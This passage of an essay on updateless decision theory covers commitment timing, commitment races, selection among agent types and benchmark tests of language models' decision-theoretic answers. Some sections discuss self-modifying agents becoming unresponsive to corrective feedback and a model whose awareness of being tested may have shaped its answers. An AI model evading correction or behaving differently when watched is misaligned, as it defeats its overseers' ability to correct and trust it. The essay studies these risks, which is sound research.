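Suppose one agent makes itself updateless on Monday and another does so on Wednesday. Both see a coin land heads on Tuesday. On Thursday, Omega asks each of them for $100 because the coin landed heads. The first agent pays, because it judges by its beliefs from Monday, when heads and tails were equally likely. The second already knew the result when it became updateless, so it refuses. Neither will change its mind, because both now judge by the beliefs they had when they became updateless.

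Likewise, a causal decision theorist that rewrites itself on Wednesday will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined it on Tuesday, because the rewrite couldn't affect a prediction already made.

Agents with different histories will therefore freeze different priors. For example, take two copies of a driver that have each met 30 opponents. 29 of the first copy's opponents swerved, and 24 of the second's. Each copy estimates the chance of an opponent swerving as the number who swerved plus one, divided by the number it met plus two, which gives about 94 percent for the first and 78 percent for the second. In the version of Chicken where a crash is worth −10, committing to go straight is better than waiting if the estimate is above about 92 percent. If both settle their policies now, the first will commit and the second will wait, although they have the same design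 and may have differed only in luck.

This undermines the hope that updateless agents will agree because they all reason from behind the same *veil of ignorance*, as if none of them knew which agent it was. Each agent would still judge by what it had learned before becoming updateless, which could be a lot, and agents that became updateless at different times would have learned different things.

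### Agents that stop too soon

Wyeth thinks researchers have mistakenly looked for an ideal agent that does well on average across all possible worlds. He argues that designers should want an agent that does well in the actual world, and that such an agent has to learn a lot before it makes irreversible commitments. He thinks an agent that can edit its own code before understanding it will usually just damage itself, and he expects agents that bind themselves very early to lose out to agents that keep learning.

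An agent that succeeded even though its prior was frozen early would worry Wyeth more. Like Demski's agent, which behaved on Earth as the inhabitants of Lizard World wanted, it might keep giving up money here for rewards in a world that its designers know isn't theirs. Wyeth counts this as an alignment failure, since the agent wouldn't be acting on its designers' goals.

He suggests two ways to keep an agent learning until it knows at least as much as its designers. One is to prevent it from modifying itself until it reaches roughly human intelligence, accepting that it doesn't tile during that time. The other is to design it not to want to modify itself, perhaps by giving it a prior that makes it cautious about such changes, or by having it trust only its designers to edit its code. Neither proposal is fully worked out. The first requires the designers to keep control, and the second requires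 them to find a suitable prior.

Wyeth's objection is mostly about timing. He thinks people who want to become updateless should start from their recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know now. He expects ideal agents to become updateless about future decisions. A reader replied that no agent is completely updateless, since it has to know something about a decision problem before it can choose a policy.

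How much an agent loses by waiting depends on how often it faces problems like those Omega poses. Wyeth thinks the real world contains essentially no such problems and that people have lost almost nothing by updating. Soto thinks equivalent situations are normal whenever agents with conflicting goals try to anticipate each other. Both could be right about the cases they have in mind. People are poor at predicting what a stranger would have done in other circumstances, so they rarely lose much by updating. AI systems that can run copies of each other may be much better at such predictions, and would then lose more by updating.

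### When to commit

Suppose committing to a policy now gains an agent 1, but costs it 20 if it would later have made a discovery that changed the policy. If the chance of such a discovery is *p*, committing is worth

1 − 20p,

so the agent should commit only if *p* is below 5 percent.

Waiting can reduce the chance that a later discovery will change the policy, but it may also reduce the gain, because others will have made their plans by then. Suppose that chance starts at 40 percent and halves every year, while the gain shrinks by a tenth every year.

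| Year of commitment | Gain | Chance of a later discovery | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 40% | −7.00 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 5% | −0.27 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2.5% | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.3% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.04% | 0.34 |

The agent does best to commit in year 7. If it learns that a rival will take the whole gain in year 3, committing earlier is still a mistake, because the expected value is negative in each of the first three years. A race therefore justifies an early commitment only if the gain from winning is large compared with what the agent might lose through ignorance.

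Soto doubts that the chance of a discovery would keep falling in this way. An agent that understands more game theory also has to deal with others that understand more, so the situations it needs to understand become more complicated too. If the chance stayed at 10 percent, the expected loss from a discovery would always be 2, and committing would never be worthwhile. His argument is strongest for commitments about rivals of similar ability. It applies less to physics or the handling of matter and energy, since understanding these doesn't make them more complicated. The agent might therefore finish learning about them long before it finishes learning about other agents.

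The agent also has to estimate *p* from its current beliefs. An agent that puts *p* at 3 percent expects to gain 0.4 by committing now, but if *p* is actually 10 percent, it loses 1 on average. Agents that have thought least about the subject are likely to make the worst estimates, and commitment races pressure these same agents to decide.

Soto expects a newly built AI system that knew only today's game theory to find a few commitments clearly good, a few clearly bad, and most hard to judge. It could make the clearly good ones and leave the rest open. The result would be something like Cook's patchwork, in which the system makes each commitment once the risk of that commitment is low enough. Soto also suggests that if people saw such a system about to make a naive commitment, they could step in and teach it things they were fairly sure were safe to know, such as safe Pareto improvements.

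### Losing the ability to learn by accident

An agent might also lose the ability to learn without deciding to stop learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a result from a 2025 paper by Wang, Dorchen and Jin on agents that rewrite themselves to increase their expected utility. Changes that improve such an agent's performance can also destroy the conditions it needs to learn from later data.

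The difficulty comes from the agent's *capacity*, roughly the range of patterns its models can fit. A straight line can't come close to most sets of ten scattered points, so if one does, that is evidence of a real trend. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through any ten points with different horizontal positions, so a perfect fit provides no evidence about the eleventh. If an agent may keep adding capacity whenever this improves the fit, no fixed amount of data is sure to be enough for it to learn. Learning can be guaranteed whatever the source of the data only if there is a limit on the capacity of all the models the agent could reach by editing itself.

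*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* applies this to the feedback that developers use to correct AI systems. A system has to learn from this feedback, so an agent that had damaged its ability to learn might no longer respond to it properly. From outside, such an agent could look like one in Cook's third phase, because correction would no longer change its behaviour, though it wouldn't have chosen a good policy first.

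However, an agent may still learn well without a guarantee that it will. Large neural networks, for example, can memorise their training data and often still do well on new data, although worst-case theory doesn't guarantee this. The result shows that self-improving agents won't necessarily remain good learners, but it doesn't show how often they would fail to.

### Dai's unsolved puzzles

Agents might also fail to become updateless because they conclude the theory is wrong. In 2023, Wei Dai wrote that he was no longer sure updateless decision theory was even on the right track. He listed problems it had revealed, including commitment races. Another was that games between updateless agents are generally more confusing than games between causal decision theorists.

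Dai's list also includes values that refer to the agent itself. Suppose a selfish agent is about to be copied, and each copy can press a button that gives it $50 and takes $100 from the other. Both copies will press, and each will end up $50 poorer. Before being copied, the agent would want to prevent this. Updateless decision theory avoids the conflict by evaluating whole histories of the world, which rules out caring especially about "me". But people do seem to care this way, and the theory doesn't explain what they should do about it.

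A related problem is how an agent should estimate where or who it is, as the absent-minded driver had to at the exit. On the updateless view, rules such as thirding and halfing express different preferences rather than different beliefs. Dai asks whether that is right and, if so, where the preferences come from.

He also asks how to define what would happen if an agent chose differently, and whether any definition leads to sensible decisions. Even with a good definition, people couldn't apply the theory as he first stated it, because it assumes that an agent can read its own source code and work out mathematically how its decisions relate to other agents' decisions.

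A very capable agent might solve all of these problems. But nobody can confidently predict that it will adopt updateless decision theory on reflection until we know what the finished theory would recommend.

### What selection would favour

The remaining puzzle on Dai's list is about which agents do well in a mixed population. Suppose agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Most players are updateless agents who know that other updateless agents will make the same choice they do, and the rest are causal decision theorists, who always defect. Players meet once, in random pairs, and can't tell which kind of agent they are facing.

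If 10 percent of the population are causal decision theorists, an updateless agent gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average by cooperating, while a causal decision theorist gets 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The updateless agents should still cooperate, because if one defected, they all would, and each would get 1. They should keep cooperating until causal decision theorists make up two-thirds of the population.

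If the kind of agent with the higher payoff multiplies, the causal decision theorists will spread until they reach that share, after which everyone will defect. Updateless agents could prevent this if they could read each other's programs and cooperate only with their own kind. Selection may therefore depend more on how well agents recognise each other than on how well they decide.

Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who stake too much. Suppose a gambler with $100 can make ten even-money bets, with a 60 percent chance of winning each. Staking everything each time gives her the highest expected wealth, about $619. But she has only a 0.6 percent chance of winning all ten bets and ending up with $102,400, and if she loses any of them she ends up with nothing. A *Kelly bettor* stakes the share of her money that makes it grow fastest in the long run, here 20 percent. If she wins six of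 the ten bets, she ends up with about $122. An agent that stakes everything on its opponents backing down resembles the first gambler. It does very well whenever its prior is right, but agents like it may not last.

The comparison counts more against aggressive policies than against updatelessness. A gambler who never reconsiders her initial plan can still choose Kelly stakes if she cares enough about avoiding ruin. Soto's argument applies to agents whose utility rises in proportion to their resources, or whose priors make conflict seem less likely than it is.

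He also gives a counterargument. Updateful agents usually avoid conflict by giving way to committed agents, so others may exploit them until they have lost most of their resources. In Chicken with the severe crash, drivers who commit and drivers who wait do equally well when one driver in twelve is committed. Committed drivers do better than those who wait when they are rarer than that and worse when they are more common, so if success leads to more copies, neither kind will completely replace the other. Selection also needs many agents and many encounters, so it would have little effect if only a few very powerful agents existed and each conflict between them happened once.

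Soto is unsure which effect would be stronger in AI training, in conflicts on Earth or between civilisations in space. He thinks an AI system's way of deciding might depend largely on the details of its history. In 2024, he wrote that it did not look more than 80 percent likely that most superintelligent systems would converge on the same clearly specified level of updatelessness, that this level would be high, that they could all trade from behind roughly the same veil of ignorance, or that they would easily coordinate without commitment races. His own estimate was below 50 percent. He didn't make clear whether these figures apply to each claim or to all of them together. He added that strong updateless commitments of the kind people now understand would probably be bad news, because they would make conflicts between such systems harder to avoid.

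### How language models answer

Researchers can already test what current language models recommend in problems with predictors and copies, although these models are not the mature agents Cook describes. The main test is DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case, and random guessing would get 40 percent of them right. The other 130 concern attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the objective questions correctly.

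Work in 2024 found that models with better objective scores agreed more with evidential decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in newer models. Objective scores and agreement both rose when a model spent more computation on its answers. Members of the DTBench team found a correlation of about 0.8 between objective scores and rejecting causal decision theory across all developers' models, with 0.97 for Anthropic's and 0.55 for OpenAI's. They don't know why. It might reflect better reasoning, but some readers suspected that Anthropic's models had learned the view from LessWrong.

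Anthropic then looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative recommends. In 90 of them, the model concluded that functional and evidential decision theory agreed, and it always followed them. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory agreed with causal but not evidential decision theory, and it followed functional decision theory ten times. In one of these cases, it refused to pay the honest researcher who writes about a possible scandal.

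This fits functional decision theory better than either rival, but the evidence has weaknesses. Anthropic had no expert judgements of what functional decision theory recommends on these questions, so the count relies on the model's own reasoning. Mythos 5 also recognised the scandal problem, named the paper it came from and stated the "expected answer", so it may have been reporting what it had read. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected its answers.

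Other tests gave similar results on Newcomb's problem, though they were less careful or less well documented. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis on language models in Newcomb-like problems, collected 5,760 responses from 15 models to 64 problems. On average, 84 percent of responses supported evidential decision theory. The models scored 93.8 percent on questions about evidential decision theory but only 48.7 percent on questions about causal decision theory, so some may have rejected causal decision theory without understanding it. Misunderstanding can't explain the DTBench results, where the models that understood the theories best favored causal decision theory least.

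*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal check from early 2026, found that all seven models tested took one box in Newcomb's problem. When the prize in the opaque box was reduced from $1 million to $1,001, two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek assumed the predictor was right 99 percent of the time, which makes one box worth about $991 and both worth about $1,010. Grok 4 calculated the same values but still took one box.

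The author suggests that Grok was reasoning more from principle. But with those odds, an updateless agent would also take both boxes, because that policy has the higher expected value before the prediction is made. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95 percent of the time. Grok's answer is therefore a mistake under causal, evidential and updateless decision theory, so a model can favour one box without following any of them.

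Models' answers also depend on how the question is worded. One reader of the DTBench analysis reported that Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. In another test, researchers asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, 100 times each, and both chose functional decision theory every time.

Training can also change such views. In 2026, the same researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a newer version of one of the models that had switched, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Players earned 1 point each if both cooperated and none if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 points and the other player lost 1. At each training step, the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. Each answer's grade was its average score against the other 15, and training reinforced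 answers graded above the group's average.

If 12 of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperator scores about 0.47 and each defector scores 1.6, while the average is 0.75. Training therefore favours defection, even though a group that always cooperated would score 1 and a group that always defected would score 0. After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On 24 of the 130 DTBench attitude questions, its answer moved from evidential to causal decision theory, and on two it moved the other way.

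The researchers had designed the training to produce this effect with little effort, and they don't expect developers to use training this direct. One reader also argued that functional decision theory probably recommends defecting here. The training rewards an answer for beating the others in its group, so two copies that cooperate gain no advantage over each other. The experiment still supports Soto's suggestion that an AI system's decision theory could depend on its training history, since brief training on one kind of game changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions.

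Very little of this evidence concerns updatelessness itself. Evidential decision theory updates on everything, and it still takes one box. The theories recommend the following in three of the standard problems:

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Letter about a possible scandal | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

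A model could take one box and refuse to pay the researcher, but still keep its $100 when Omega asks for it. To find out whether models are updateless, researchers would need to test them on many problems like counterfactual mugging. Ideally, the models wouldn't recognise the problems from the literature and would have something at stake besides giving the expected answer.
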